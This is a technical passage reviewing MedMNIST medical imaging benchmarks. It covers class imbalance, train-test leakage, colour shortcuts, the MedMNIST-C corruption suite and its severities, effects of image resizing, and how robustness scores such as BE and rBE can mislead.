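The balance column shows Shannon's equitability, which is 1 when all classes are equally common and approaches 0 as one class takes over. If there are K classes and class k makes up a share p_k of the images, it is

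$$E=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k$$

With two classes, a value of 0.84 means that the classes make up about 73% and 27% of the images. A program that gave the more common answer for every BreastMNIST image would therefore be right about 73% of the time, which makes the network's 86.3% less impressive.

Accuracy seems a poor measure for DermaMNIST and ChestMNIST, although Yang and colleagues say it is a good one because their datasets have no severe class imbalance. On DermaMNIST, ResNet-18's accuracy of 73.5% is only a few points above the 67% that comes from always predicting the largest class. The problem is worse on ChestMNIST. Most X-rays lack any given one of the 14 findings, so answering "no" every time would do about as well as the network's 94.7%. The network's AUC on that set, 0.768, gives a better idea of what it learned.

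In two of the datasets, the class proportions differ between the training and test sets. The four OCTMNIST classes are equally common in the test set but not in the training set. In PneumoniaMNIST, the larger class makes up about 74% of the training images but about 63% of the test images. Part of any error on the uncorrupted test sets may therefore come from training the network on different class proportions.

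### What the choice of set commits a tester to

The choice of set also determines the medical question being tested. Only six of the twelve sets, those with chest X-rays, skin, retinas and breasts, are mainly about recognising disease. In the organ sets, the task is to identify which organ a slice shows. BloodMNIST contains only normal cells, taken from people without blood disease or infection. PathMNIST is partly about disease, since tumour is one of its nine tissue types. If blur lowers accuracy on OrganAMNIST, the network has become worse at telling organs apart, such as a liver from a kidney, but blur could affect its ability to find a liver tumour more or less than that.

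The choice of collection also determines which patients are represented. PneumoniaMNIST contains only children, so it poorly represents the adult chest X-rays of most hospital wards. ChestMNIST contains the same 112,120 NIH X-rays from which DeGrave and colleagues drew their COVID-19 negatives. A program extracted its labels from text, so some apparent classification errors will be labeling mistakes.

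RetinaMNIST's labels are ordered grades, but accuracy ignores the order. Mistaking the mildest grade for the next one counts the same as mistaking it for the most severe. If a corruption shifts many predictions by one grade, accuracy will fall sharply even though the clinical harm may be modest.

Averaging over all twelve sets keeps a result from depending on a single task, and Yang and colleagues encourage users to report that average. ResNet-18's average accuracy is 81.9%. But three of the sets show the same 201 CT scans from different directions, so abdominal CT gets a quarter of the weight and breast ultrasound gets a twelfth. A method that happens to suit CT slices will therefore look better than it would if each type of imaging had equal weight. The 2D sets also contain no MRI, so they can't test how a classifier handles the image faults particular to MRI.

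### Larger images: MedMNIST+

In January 2024 the maintainers released MedMNIST+, which offers the 2D sets at 64 × 64, 128 × 128 and 224 × 224 pixels and the 3D sets at 64 × 64 × 64. They intended it partly as a standard test for medical foundation models. The 224 × 224 images have 64 times as many pixels as the originals and match the input size of many networks pretrained on photographs.

The larger versions of MedMNIST images do not always contain more detail. The source images of TissueMNIST measure only 32 × 32 pixels, so a 224-pixel version must be an enlargement. Some of the source X-rays for PneumoniaMNIST are only 127 pixels along one side. Enlarged images like these are already soft before a tester adds any blur.

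The results "at 224 pixels" in the 2023 paper also need care because, as Yang and colleagues note, they made those images by enlarging the 28-pixel ones, which added no detail. The network's average accuracy barely changed, from 81.9% to 82.1%. Abhishek and colleagues criticise this practice because shrinking the images to 28 pixels removes the fine structures that dermatologists look for, and enlarging them cannot restore those structures.

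Doerrich and colleagues used the MedMNIST+ images to measure how image resolution affects classification. They compared ten networks on all twelve sets at all four sizes. Five were CNNs and five were vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and learn how much each patch should draw on the others. They tested each network with end-to-end training, linear probing and k-nearest neighbours. End-to-end training adjusts all the network's parameters, while linear probing keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only a new final layer. The k-nearest neighbours method needs no training. It finds the 11 training images whose internal representations in the network are closest to that of the new image, and assigns the most common label among them. They repeated each training run with three random seeds.

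The table shows average accuracy over the twelve sets, in per cent, for some of the networks they trained end to end.

| Network | 28 pixels | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (CNN) | 82.3 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| DenseNet-121 (CNN) | 80.3 | 84.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| ResNet-18 (CNN) | 79.7 | 83.4 | 85.7 | 86.2 |
| EfficientNet-B4 (CNN) | 73.2 | 79.4 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
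| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 78.2 | 83.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 78.5 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 84.8 |

Most of the accuracy gain comes before 128 pixels. Across all ten networks and all three ways of using them, median accuracy rose by 4.5 points from 28 to 64 pixels, 2.4 points from 64 to 128, and 0.7 points from 128 to 224. "Saturation" is a slightly strong word, because every network still improved from 128 to 224 pixels when averaged over the sets and the three methods, and the gain was statistically significant (p = 0.002). The transformers in the table gained more from this last step than most of the CNNs, perhaps because they were designed for 224-pixel images.

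These averages could also hide a dataset in which the last step matters a lot. Doerrich and colleagues recommend small images for trying out ideas, and they expect the best size to depend on the dataset. Scores on corrupted images of different sizes are comparable only if the tester adjusts the corruption to the size, because a blur that spreads each point over five pixels covers 18% of the width of a 28-pixel image but 2% of the width of a 224-pixel one.

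Doerrich and colleagues conclude that CNNs beat transformers when all the parameters are trained. CNNs do have the highest averages, but a CNN, EfficientNet-B4, also has the lowest average at 224 pixels, and the plain transformer ViT-B/16 is only 0.2 points behind ResNet-18. The choice of network within each family matters more than the choice of family. Transformers have a clearer advantage when the pretrained network stays fixed. With linear probing at 224 pixels, a transformer pretrained by DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled photographs, reached 85.1%, compared with 82.2% for the best CNN. All these scores are for clean images, and Doerrich and colleagues did not test robustness.

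### How much 156 images can show

BreastMNIST has only 156 test images, of which about 42 belong to the smaller class. ResNet-18's accuracy of 86.3% means it classified about 135 of the 156 correctly. If the images are independent, the standard error is √(0.863 × 0.137 / 156), or 2.8 percentage points. The Wilson method, which works better than the usual formula when the sample is small, gives a 95% confidence interval of 80.0% to 90.8%.

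Yang and colleagues tested seven methods on these images, and their accuracies, from 80.3% to 86.3%, all lie inside that one interval. The best and worst methods differ by about nine images, so a ranking based on the published averages means very little. The methods may still not be equally good, and because they all classified the same images, an image-by-image comparison might separate them. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many images, which is the size of PneumoniaMNIST's test set.

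Ten corruptions at five severities would turn the 156 images into 7,800, but they would still show the same 156 examples of breast tissue, so corrupting the images does not make up for the small test set. The drop in accuracy is easier to measure than the accuracy itself, because the same images are tested clean and corrupted. Suppose a blur makes 12 correct answers wrong and 2 wrong answers right. The classifier then gets 10 fewer images right, and its accuracy falls by 6.4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.6 points. Treating the clean and blurred images as two separate samples would widen the margin to about 8.2 points, and the tester could not rule out chance as the cause of the drop.

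A large test set can make a result look more reliable than it is. For TissueMNIST's 47,280 test images, the same calculation gives a margin of only 0.4 points, but all the cells in the dataset come from three tissue specimens. The test set contains almost exactly a fifth of the cells, which would be unlikely if Yang and colleagues had kept whole specimens apart, so cells from the same specimen are almost certainly in both the training and test sets. As with the Camelyon17 slides, the margin doesn't include the added uncertainty of testing on a new source, which here would be a fourth specimen.

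### The same lesions twice in DermaMNIST

DermaMNIST contains the 10,015 images of HAM10000, a collection of pigmented skin lesions from Australia and Austria. Many show the same lesion from another angle or at another magnification, so there are only 7,470 different lesions. Yang and colleagues split the images into training, validation and test sets without accounting for these repeats. Abhishek and colleagues obtained the original file names from them, compared these with the lesion numbers in HAM10000, and found that 1,006 lesions appeared in more than one set.

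Abhishek and colleagues also searched for duplicates that the lesion numbers had missed. They used software to rank all pairs of images by similarity, then took the top 1,000 pairs and inspected by eye those with different lesion numbers. They found 18 more pairs that showed the same lesion, including seven whose two images were in different parts of the split. They then moved every affected validation and test image into the training set, which shrank the test set by 39%, from 2,005 images to 1,227.

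ResNet-18 scored 82.5% on the corrected set at 28 pixels, against 73.5% in the original benchmark, even though it could no longer recognise lesions from training. Abhishek and colleagues warn against comparing the two numbers, because the corrected version has more training images and a different, smaller test set. They suspect that the leak inflated earlier scores, but their experiment doesn't measure by how much.

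The corrected set is called DermaMNIST-C, where the C stands for "corrected", not "corrupted" as in MedMNIST-C. Another version, DermaMNIST-E, uses all 10,015 images for training and 1,511 images from a separate competition test set for testing. ResNet-18's accuracy on this test set was 67.6% at 28 pixels and 68.5% at 224. DermaMNIST-E is the safer of the two for a clean baseline without leakage, but it is harder, and its scores can't be compared with older DermaMNIST results.

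Checking for such overlaps has become easier. *MedMNIST*, the collection's code repository by Yang, Shi and colleagues, provides a file for each set that links every image to its name in the source dataset. If the source also identifies patients, a tester can use the file to keep all of a patient's images in the same part of the split.

BreastMNIST may have problems too. *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* evaluates on the other 2D sets but excludes this one because of reported inconsistencies in its source images.

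### PathMNIST: another hospital, and clues in the colour

PathMNIST's training and validation images come from a dataset called NCT-CRC-HE-100K. Its 7,180 test images come from a separate dataset, which Yang and colleagues say is from "a different clinical center". If so, the official test score measures accuracy under a mild natural distribution shift, and a corruption test on PathMNIST adds blur or noise on top of that shift.

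The evidence that the test images come from a different centre is thin. Yang and colleagues do not name the other centre. According to *MSRANetV2* (2025), the larger dataset came from two institutions, the National Center for Tumor Diseases and the University Medical Center Mannheim. The training images may therefore already mix two centres, and the test images could come from one of them. Until their source is confirmed, it is safer to describe the test images as a separate collection than to count the score as external validation.

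The validation set is a poor substitute for an in-distribution test. The 100,000 patches come from only 86 patients, an average of more than 1,100 each. Yang and colleagues probably divided the patches individually, because a division by patient would be unlikely to give a split as close to 9:1 as 89,996 training and 10,004 validation patches. Accuracy on the validation set would then be partly due to training on tissue from the same patients.

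The colours are a problem too. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) reports that the creators of NCT-CRC-HE-100K normalised them with Macenko's method, which adjusts the stains on different slides towards a common appearance. Ignatov and Malivenko (2024), in *NCT-CRC-HE*, judged the normalisation inappropriate and also found severe JPEG compression artefacts that differed between the tissue classes. Rodrigues et al. (2026), in *Quantifying Color and Distortion Biases in the NCT-CRC-HE-100K Histopathology Dataset*, describe the colours as class-dependent too.

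A network can thus learn to classify some tissues by their tint or by traces of compression, without using features of the cells. Zech and colleagues found a similar shortcut in chest X-rays, but here it could exist within a single dataset. The shortcut also makes corruption tests harder to interpret. If a tester changes the colours or compresses the images again, accuracy may fall because the network has lost a clue that no pathologist would use. The drop will then overstate how much the change obscures the tissue.

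Image size probably affects this. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and shrinking a patch from 224 to 28 pixels reduces each block to a single pixel. Most compression traces should disappear in the small version, while the differences in colour remain. A network can use both at 224 pixels.

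## Making the corrupted test sets: MedMNIST-C and its alternatives

MedMNIST-C contains corrupted versions of the test images from the twelve 2D MedMNIST datasets. A program corrupts the 224 × 224 versions of these images and leaves the labels unchanged. The training and validation images stay clean. Di Salvo and colleagues group the corruptions into five families (digital, noise, blur, colour and task-specific) and give each corruption five severity levels. The corruptions and their settings differ between datasets.

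### Earlier benchmarks for single specialities

The single-speciality tests that preceded MedMNIST-C date from 2020 to 2023. Di Salvo and colleagues based their skin corruptions partly on a 2021 benchmark by Maron and colleagues.

The two pathology benchmarks imitate the same faults in different ways. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses ordinary image processing to apply nine corruptions to images of lymph nodes and cervical cells. Most correspond to a known fault. Defocus blur occurs when the scanner's autofocus is inaccurate, and motion blur when the sample moves during the exposure. Air under the glass coverslip forms bubbles, and pathologists leave pen marks where they have outlined a region. Pixelation imitates a mismatch in magnification. If a classifier was trained on slides scanned at 40×, a laboratory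 that scans at 20× has to double the size of its images, which makes them coarse.

In *Assessing and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models with Corruption Emulation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to simulate the physical causes of 21 corruptions. For staining faults, they separated the two usual stains, haematoxylin and eosin, and changed the concentration of each. For cracks, they used engineering software to calculate how a thin sheet of tissue deforms under tension. They computed defocus blur separately for red, green and blue light, using the wavelength of each and the properties of the lens. They applied 19 of the corruptions to one of their datasets, the collection of colon tissue images from which PathMNIST was made.

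MedMNIST-C has 11 corruptions for the same tissue. They include changes in brightness, contrast and saturation, but none strengthens one stain relative to the other. This gap matters because staining differences were the main source of variation between the hospitals in Camelyon17.

### The corruptions for each imaging method

All twelve sets receive the two digital corruptions, JPEG compression and pixelation. The table lists the other corruptions. A ± means an increase and a decrease, counted as two separate corruptions, and a minus sign means only a decrease.

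| Sets | Noise | Blur | Colour | Task-specific | Total with digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, BloodMNIST | none | defocus, motion | brightness ±, contrast ±, saturation | stain deposit, bubble | 11 |
| ChestMNIST, PneumoniaMNIST, the three organ sets | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Gaussian | brightness ±, contrast ± | gamma ± | 13 |
| DermaMNIST | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | defocus, motion, zoom | brightness ±, contrast ± | black corners, characters | 15 |
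| RetinaMNIST | Gaussian, speckle | defocus, motion | brightness −, contrast − | none | 8 |
| TissueMNIST | impulse | Gaussian | brightness ±, contrast ± | none | 8 |
| OCTMNIST | speckle | defocus, motion | contrast − | none | 6 |
| BreastMNIST | speckle | motion | brightness ±, contrast − | none | 7 |

That makes 131 combinations of dataset and corruption, or 655 corrupted test sets at five severities. For the retinal photographs, the paper's text lists Gaussian and defocus blur, but its table lists defocus and motion blur, so the code is the better source for the exact list.

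Stain deposits on microscope slides are particles of stain that did not dissolve fully. Differences between lamps and scanners change the brightness, contrast and saturation. A dermatoscope's round field of view leaves black corners in a rectangular photograph, and some cameras print characters over the image. DermaMNIST's list of corruptions has no change in saturation or hue, which is probably wise, since dermatologists use colour to diagnose lesions.

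The four kinds of noise differ in which pixels they affect and by how much. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel. Shot noise imitates the random variation in photon counts. Impulse noise turns scattered pixels black or white, as a faulty sensor might. Speckle noise, as Hendrycks and Dietterich define it, tends to be larger in brighter pixels.

Ultrasound images contain speckle because tissue scatters the sound waves, and the scattered waves reinforce or cancel one another. Light waves cause a similar grain in optical coherence tomography (OCT), where it also lowers contrast. The clean images in BreastMNIST and OCTMNIST already contain natural speckle, so the corruption adds more of it. X-ray images have no speckle of this kind, so the "speckle" in the chest and organ sets is noise that increases with brightness.

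The organ sets have the same list of corruptions as the chest X-rays because CT also uses X-rays, but this is a rough approximation. A CT scanner computes each slice from many measurements taken at different angles, so the noise in neighbouring pixels is correlated, while the usual noise functions alter each pixel independently. The list also lacks the streaks that metal implants cause. Gamma correction suits both CT and X-ray images better, because software often uses it to adjust the brightness of X-ray images. It raises each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a fixed power, which changes mid-greys most and leaves pure black and white unchanged.

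### Brightness from severity 1 to 5

Di Salvo and colleagues also released a Python package that makes the corrupted test sets. Given a folder of clean images and the dataset's name, the package looks up the corruptions and their severity settings in `registry.py` and creates the altered test sets. The ready-made files online take up 183.6 GB. They leave out TissueMNIST for lack of space, so testers have to generate that set with the package. With 47,280 test images, eight corruptions and five severities, it would contain nearly 1.9 million images.

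Di Salvo and colleagues give the example of increased brightness, with an intensity of 1.1 at severity 1 and 1.9 at severity 5. The table is based on the assumptions that this number multiplies every pixel value and that it rises by the same amount at each severity level. Pixel values cannot go above 255, which is white.

| Severity | Factor | Pixel of 60 | Pixel of 120 | Pixel of 180 | Pixels above this value turn white |
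|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 66 | 132 | 198 | 232 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 78 | 156 | 234 | 196 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 90 | 180 | 255 | 170 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 102 | 204 | 255 | 150 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 114 | 228 | 255 | 134 |

At severity 1, a classifier could undo the change by dividing pixel values by 1.1, except in the brightest parts of the image. At severity 5, every pixel in the upper half of the scale becomes white, and the differences between those pixels cannot be recovered. Those differences can matter for diagnosis on a chest X-ray, where pneumonia appears as a pale patch.

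### How developers choose the severities

Di Salvo and colleagues set their severity levels after reviewing the literature on each imaging method. Huang and colleagues asked senior pathologists to confirm the most severe level that could plausibly occur, then divided the range below it into equal steps. The pathologists' confirmation grounds the highest level in practice, but equal increases in a setting may not be equally harmful to a diagnosis.

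*MedFM-Robust* defines its levels by how much the image changes, measured with the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows and equals 1 if they are identical. Level 1 covers an SSIM of 0.90 to 0.98, and each further level is about 0.1 lower, down to 0.50 to 0.59 at level 5. A program searches for a setting of each perturbation that gives an SSIM in the right range. Some perturbations never become strong enough for level 5, in which case the search stops after a maximum number of attempts.

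For brightness, the two scales are easy to compare. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, the index for a window is

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

Here μ is the mean pixel value in the original window x or the altered window y, σ² is the variance, and σ_xy is the covariance of x and y. If no pixel reaches white, multiplying every pixel by a multiplies the mean by a, the variance by a² and the covariance by a. Both fractions then equal 2a/(1 + a²). The five factors in the brightness table give SSIM values of 0.99, 0.93, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.68. Severity 1 would be too weak to count as level 1 in *MedFM-Robust*, and severity 5 would count only as level 4. Readers therefore need to know which benchmark was used to interpret a drop in accuracy "at severity 3".

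SSIM is also a poor measure of how much medical content an image has lost. Moving an image sideways by a few pixels can lower its SSIM a lot without hiding anything, but erasing a lesion that covers 1% of the image would lower the average SSIM by only about 0.01 or 0.02.

### Whether the label is still correct

A corruption test assumes that the original label still fits the altered image, but after a strong blur it may not. Suppose a retinal photograph shows mild diabetic retinopathy as a red dot two pixels across and 50 grey levels darker than its surroundings. If a defocus blur spreads each point over a disc ten pixels across, the dot covers about 25 times its original area and is only two levels darker than its surroundings. An eye doctor who saw only the blurred photograph might well call the retina healthy, but the test would count that answer from a classifier as an error.

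Di Salvo and colleagues do not report having clinicians check whether their corrupted images remain readable. Zhang, Sun and colleagues had experts examine three images from each of their two datasets under all nine corruptions and five severities, which made 135 altered images per dataset. The experts judged 127 of the lymph node images and 130 of the cervical cell images likely to occur in practice. They could still classify 118 and 127 correctly, respectively.

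The experts therefore failed on 17 of the 135 lymph node images, or about 13%. If the failures were concentrated among the 27 images at severity 5, more than half of those could have been too corrupted to label, but the totals don't show how the failures were distributed. Three original images per dataset are also too few to represent a speciality. Still, this is better evidence than an assurance that the corruptions are realistic, because an image can be realistic but unreadable, like those that radiology departments discard every day.

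Tests on photographs have the same problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted the severities in ImageNet-C to range from "negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026) uses ImageNet-C but leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object. Someone testing medical classifiers could do the same, or report each severity separately so that readers can disregard the levels they do not trust. Having clinicians classify a sample of the corrupted images without seeing the originals would be better still. If they also fail at severity 5, a classifier's errors there are weak evidence that it lacks robustness.

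Images too corrupted to show their labelled class are a bigger problem for measuring how far accuracy falls than for comparing two classifiers, since both classifiers are tested on the same unreadable images.

### Why image size matters

Di Salvo and colleagues designed their corruptions for images of 224 × 224 pixels, but many researchers test at 28 or 32 pixels. Shrinking the corrupted images to these sizes makes some corruptions almost disappear while others keep their full strength.

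Shrinking an image to half its width usually replaces each block of four pixels with their average. If all four pixels have the value 100 and noise moves each one up or down by 20, they might become 120, 80, 120 and 120. Their average is then 110, so the error has fallen from 20 to 10. Other blocks can have an error of 0 or 20, but the typical error is 10. Averaging n pixels divides the standard deviation of independent noise by √n. If the tester instead brightens the original block by a factor of 1.5, all four pixels become 150 and so does their average.

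The table applies this rule to noise with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels.

| Width when corrupted | Width when tested | Original pixels per final pixel | Noise after shrinking | Brightness factor after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 28 | 64 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 224 | 32 | 49 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 128 | 28 | about 21 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 32 | 4 | 10 | 1.5 |

Shrinking an image after corrupting it can remove pixelation entirely. Suppose a program replaces every 4 × 4 block of a 224-pixel image with its average. Shrinking the image to 28 pixels then averages 8 × 8 blocks, each made up of four of the smaller blocks. The result is the same as shrinking the original image. A blur three pixels wide also leaves little trace, but large black corners remain. For a chest X-ray set, the mean over all 13 corruptions would then depend mostly on the six changes in brightness, contrast and gamma.

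These figures apply to programs that shrink an image by averaging the pixels in each block. A program that keeps only one pixel from each block does not reduce the noise.

The third row of the table is for LiteMed-ViT, a very small transformer that *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers* tests on three MedMNIST sets. Its developers ran the official code on 128-pixel images and then shrank them to 28 pixels. If the code's settings are fixed in pixels, each blur is 1.75 times as wide relative to the image as it would be at 224 pixels. The noise left after shrinking is also 1.75 times as strong as it would be if the images had started at 224 pixels. The developers acknowledge that their scores can be used to compare their own models with each other, but not with published MedMNIST-C results.

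Mouton and colleagues tested at 32 pixels. They state that they shrank their images from 64 pixels, but not at what size they applied the corruptions. The second row of the table applies if they used the ready-made files, and the fourth row applies if they ran the corruptions on the 64-pixel images. Noise would be 3.5 times as strong in the fourth row as in the second. Their comparison of training methods is still fair if every model saw the same images, but another team could not reproduce the scores from the description alone.

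Shrinking an image after corrupting it can be realistic. In a hospital, the noise arises in the machine, and the classifier's software shrinks the image afterwards. If shrinking removes most of the noise, a classifier with small inputs is less exposed to it. Even 224 pixels is small compared with the original chest X-rays in ChestMNIST, which were 1,024 pixels wide. By the same reasoning, independent noise of 20 levels at 224 pixels corresponds to about 91 levels in the original, and few radiologists would accept an X-ray that noisy.

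Another option is to design the corruptions for the model's input size. *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture* (2023) tests on 64-pixel photographs from Tiny-ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet-C made for small images, because shrinking ImageNet-C might have altered its corruptions. Applying the 224-pixel settings directly to 28-pixel images would make the blurs too wide for the image. Whichever method they choose, testers need to report the sizes at which they corrupted and tested the images, and how they shrank them.

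### Other sets of corruptions

Some researchers apply their own corruptions to the MedMNIST images. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) tested a compact transformer called ZACH-ViT on seven of the sets. They applied the same five corruptions to each: Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur, a change in brightness and contrast, JPEG compression, and cutout, which blanks out part of the image. They used three severities of each corruption, which produced 15 altered versions of every test set.

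A short general list of corruptions is easy to apply and is the same for every dataset. But it leaves out bubbles, stain deposits and ultrasound speckle, and cutout, which blanks out part of the image, can invalidate labels. If the blank area covers the tumour in a breast ultrasound, nothing in the image supports the label "malignant". Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero cite MedMNIST-C as motivation, but they average over different corruptions, so their average doesn't measure the same thing as one over MedMNIST-C's corruptions.

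MediMeta-C also applies the same corruptions to every dataset. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, built it to test models that link images with text. It covers five datasets (blood cells, mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and OCT scans), each with seven corruptions at five severities, which gives 175 corrupted sets. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* lists the seven as Gaussian noise, impulse noise, motion blur, zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation. Imam and colleagues also mention JPEG artefacts, which would make eight.

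Imam and colleagues criticise MedMNIST-C for using low-resolution images and corruptions specific to each imaging method, and for ignoring that medical images contain less fine detail than photographs. The resolution criticism fits the original 28-pixel collection better than MedMNIST-C, which uses 224-pixel images, although some of these are enlarged from smaller ones. Whether specific corruptions are a weakness depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to know whether a model tolerates motion blur better in X-rays than in retinal photographs needs the same blur in both, which MedMNIST-C does not offer. But a hospital testing a skin-lesion classifier has more use for corruptions specific to skin images, such as black corners.

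Imam and colleagues support their claim that MediMeta-C is realistic by showing that its corruptions shift the images' frequency content and a network's internal representations of them. This confirms that the corruptions change the images substantially, but not that the changes resemble those from a real scanner. To show that, they would need to compare the corrupted images with faulty images from hospitals.

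Imam and colleagues use MediMeta-C and MedMNIST-C together, but the two may share test images. Both have 624 test images for pneumonia and 1,000 for OCT, so these are probably two versions of the same images. If so, similar results on the two benchmarks would be weaker confirmation than they appear.

*MedFM-Robust* has the longest list, with 40 perturbations for eight imaging methods. Twelve are general and include rotation, scaling and shifting, which MedMNIST-C lacks. The other 28 are specific to an imaging method. One for CT imitates the false darkening in the middle of the body that occurs because tissue absorbs low-energy X-rays first. Others imitate a gradual change in brightness across an MRI image, the pattern left on an X-ray by the grid that blocks scattered radiation, and the gap that a blink leaves in an OCT scan.

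These specific perturbations seem worth the effort, since they accounted for 9 of the 15 most damaging perturbations in the benchmark's segmentation tests. But *MedFM-Robust* tests models that outline structures, answer questions about an image, locate objects or write captions. To use it for a classifier with a fixed list of labels, a tester would have to apply its perturbations to a different set of labelled images and check again that the labels are still correct.

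## Scoring a model on corrupted images

MedMNIST-C turns one clean test set into as many as 75 corrupted ones, so testers need a way to combine the scores. Researchers use several formulas, and the choice of formula can change which of two networks looks more robust.

### Mean corrupted accuracy, BE and rBE

The simplest summary is mean corrupted accuracy (mCA), the average accuracy over every corruption and severity. If C is the set of corruptions and Acc with the subscripts c and s is the accuracy under corruption c at severity s, then

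$$\text{mCA}=\frac{1}{5\,|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{s=1}^{5}\text{Acc}_{c,s}$$

The mCA is how often the network would be right if every corruption and severity were equally common. *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers* gives an mCA of 72.5% for a ResNet-18 on BloodMNIST. The network's accuracy fell from 89.6% at severity 1 to 58.8% at severity 5, a difference of more than 30 points that can't be seen from the mean alone.

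Di Salvo and colleagues work with the balanced error E, which is 1 minus the balanced accuracy, because class sizes in several of the sets are very unequal. Following ImageNet-C, they divide each network's error by that of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012. Some corruptions harm every network much more than others do, and without this division they would dominate the average. For each corruption c, the normalised balanced error (BE) is

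$$\text{BE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}$$

They then average over the corruptions and multiply by 100. AlexNet therefore always scores 100, and a network with half AlexNet's error under every corruption scores 50. BE is useful for finding which network makes fewer errors on corrupted images.

The relative balanced error (rBE) measures how much error the corruption adds, again compared with AlexNet:

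$$\text{rBE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{c,s}-E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The two scores can point in opposite directions. The table shows invented balanced errors, in per cent, for one corruption.

| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25 | 30 | 34 | 40 | 48 | 58 | 210 |
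| New network | 15 | 24 | 28 | 34 | 42 | 52 | 180 |

The new network's BE is 180/210, or 86. Its rBE is (180 − 5 × 15) / (210 − 5 × 25), which is 105/85, or 124. The new network makes fewer errors than AlexNet at every severity, but its error rises more from its clean level. A hospital choosing between the two should prefer the new network, so BE is the better guide for that choice. The rBE matters more to someone who has seen only a good clean score and wants to know how far performance might fall.

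Computing BE or rBE requires AlexNet's errors on the same images. xAILab Bamberg, the group that made MedMNIST-C, lists normalisation baselines and evaluation tools among the released code on its *Dataset* web page. These baselines presumably apply to 224-pixel images, so a tester working at 28 pixels would have to train and test an AlexNet at that size.

### The MedMNIST-C architecture table

Di Salvo and colleagues compared five networks on all twelve sets. They started with networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained each one on the clean images of each set for up to 100 passes, stopping earlier if the validation score no longer improved. They did this with three random seeds. The table shows their averages over the twelve sets. The two columns on points lost are calculated from the balanced accuracies.

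| Network | Clean balanced accuracy (%) | Corrupted balanced accuracy (%) | Points lost | Points lost, AlexNet = 100 | rBE | BE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 15.8 | 100 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 19.2 | 122 | 166.1 | 131.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 20.4 | 129 | 148.4 | 114.8 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 14.6 | 92 | 114.0 | 93.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 6.9 | 44 | 59.9 | 76.3 |

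VGG16 loses fewer points than AlexNet on average, 14.6 against 15.8, but has a worse rBE, 114 against 100. This is because the published rBE averages the ratios of VGG16's losses to AlexNet's. Dividing VGG16's average loss by AlexNet's would give 92 instead. The next table shows the effect with two corruptions and invented losses.

| | AlexNet loses | Other network loses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
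| JPEG compression | 2 points | 4 points | 200% |
| Motion blur | 30 points | 24 points | 80% |
| Average | 16 points | 14 points | 140% |

The other network loses 14 points on average, which is 87.5% of the first network's 16. But the average of the two ratios is 140%, because doubling a very small loss affects it more than cutting a large loss by six points. Something similar probably happened to VGG16, whose BE is 128 for the digital corruptions (JPEG compression and pixelation) but between 80 and 91 for the other four families.

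Averaging the ratios is reasonable if every corruption should count equally as a comparison with AlexNet. The average is less informative about patients because, if the classes are equally common, the two extra points lost under compression mean two more errors per hundred images, while the six points saved under blur mean six fewer. Di Salvo and colleagues write that VGG16 "exhibits a severe performance drop", but its drop in points is smaller than AlexNet's.

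The rBE is also unstable when AlexNet loses little balanced accuracy. If another network loses three points, the ratio is 300% when AlexNet loses one point and 600% when it loses half a point. BreastMNIST has 156 test images, so one image changes the balanced accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points. If AlexNet did slightly better on the corrupted images than on the clean ones, the ratio for a network that got worse would be negative. BE has less of this problem because AlexNet's total error is rarely close to zero. Dividing the average errors gives VGG16 a BE of 92, almost the same as the published 93.0.

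ViT-B/16 starts from nearly the same clean score as AlexNet and loses 6.9 points. Dividing the averages would give it an rBE of 44 instead of the published 59.9. It has the lowest rBE either way, as well as the lowest BE and the highest corrupted accuracy, so the conclusion that it was the most robust of the five networks doesn't depend on the formula. The order at the bottom does depend on it, because ResNet-50, which Di Salvo and colleagues call the least robust network, has the worst rBE, but DenseNet-121 loses more points.

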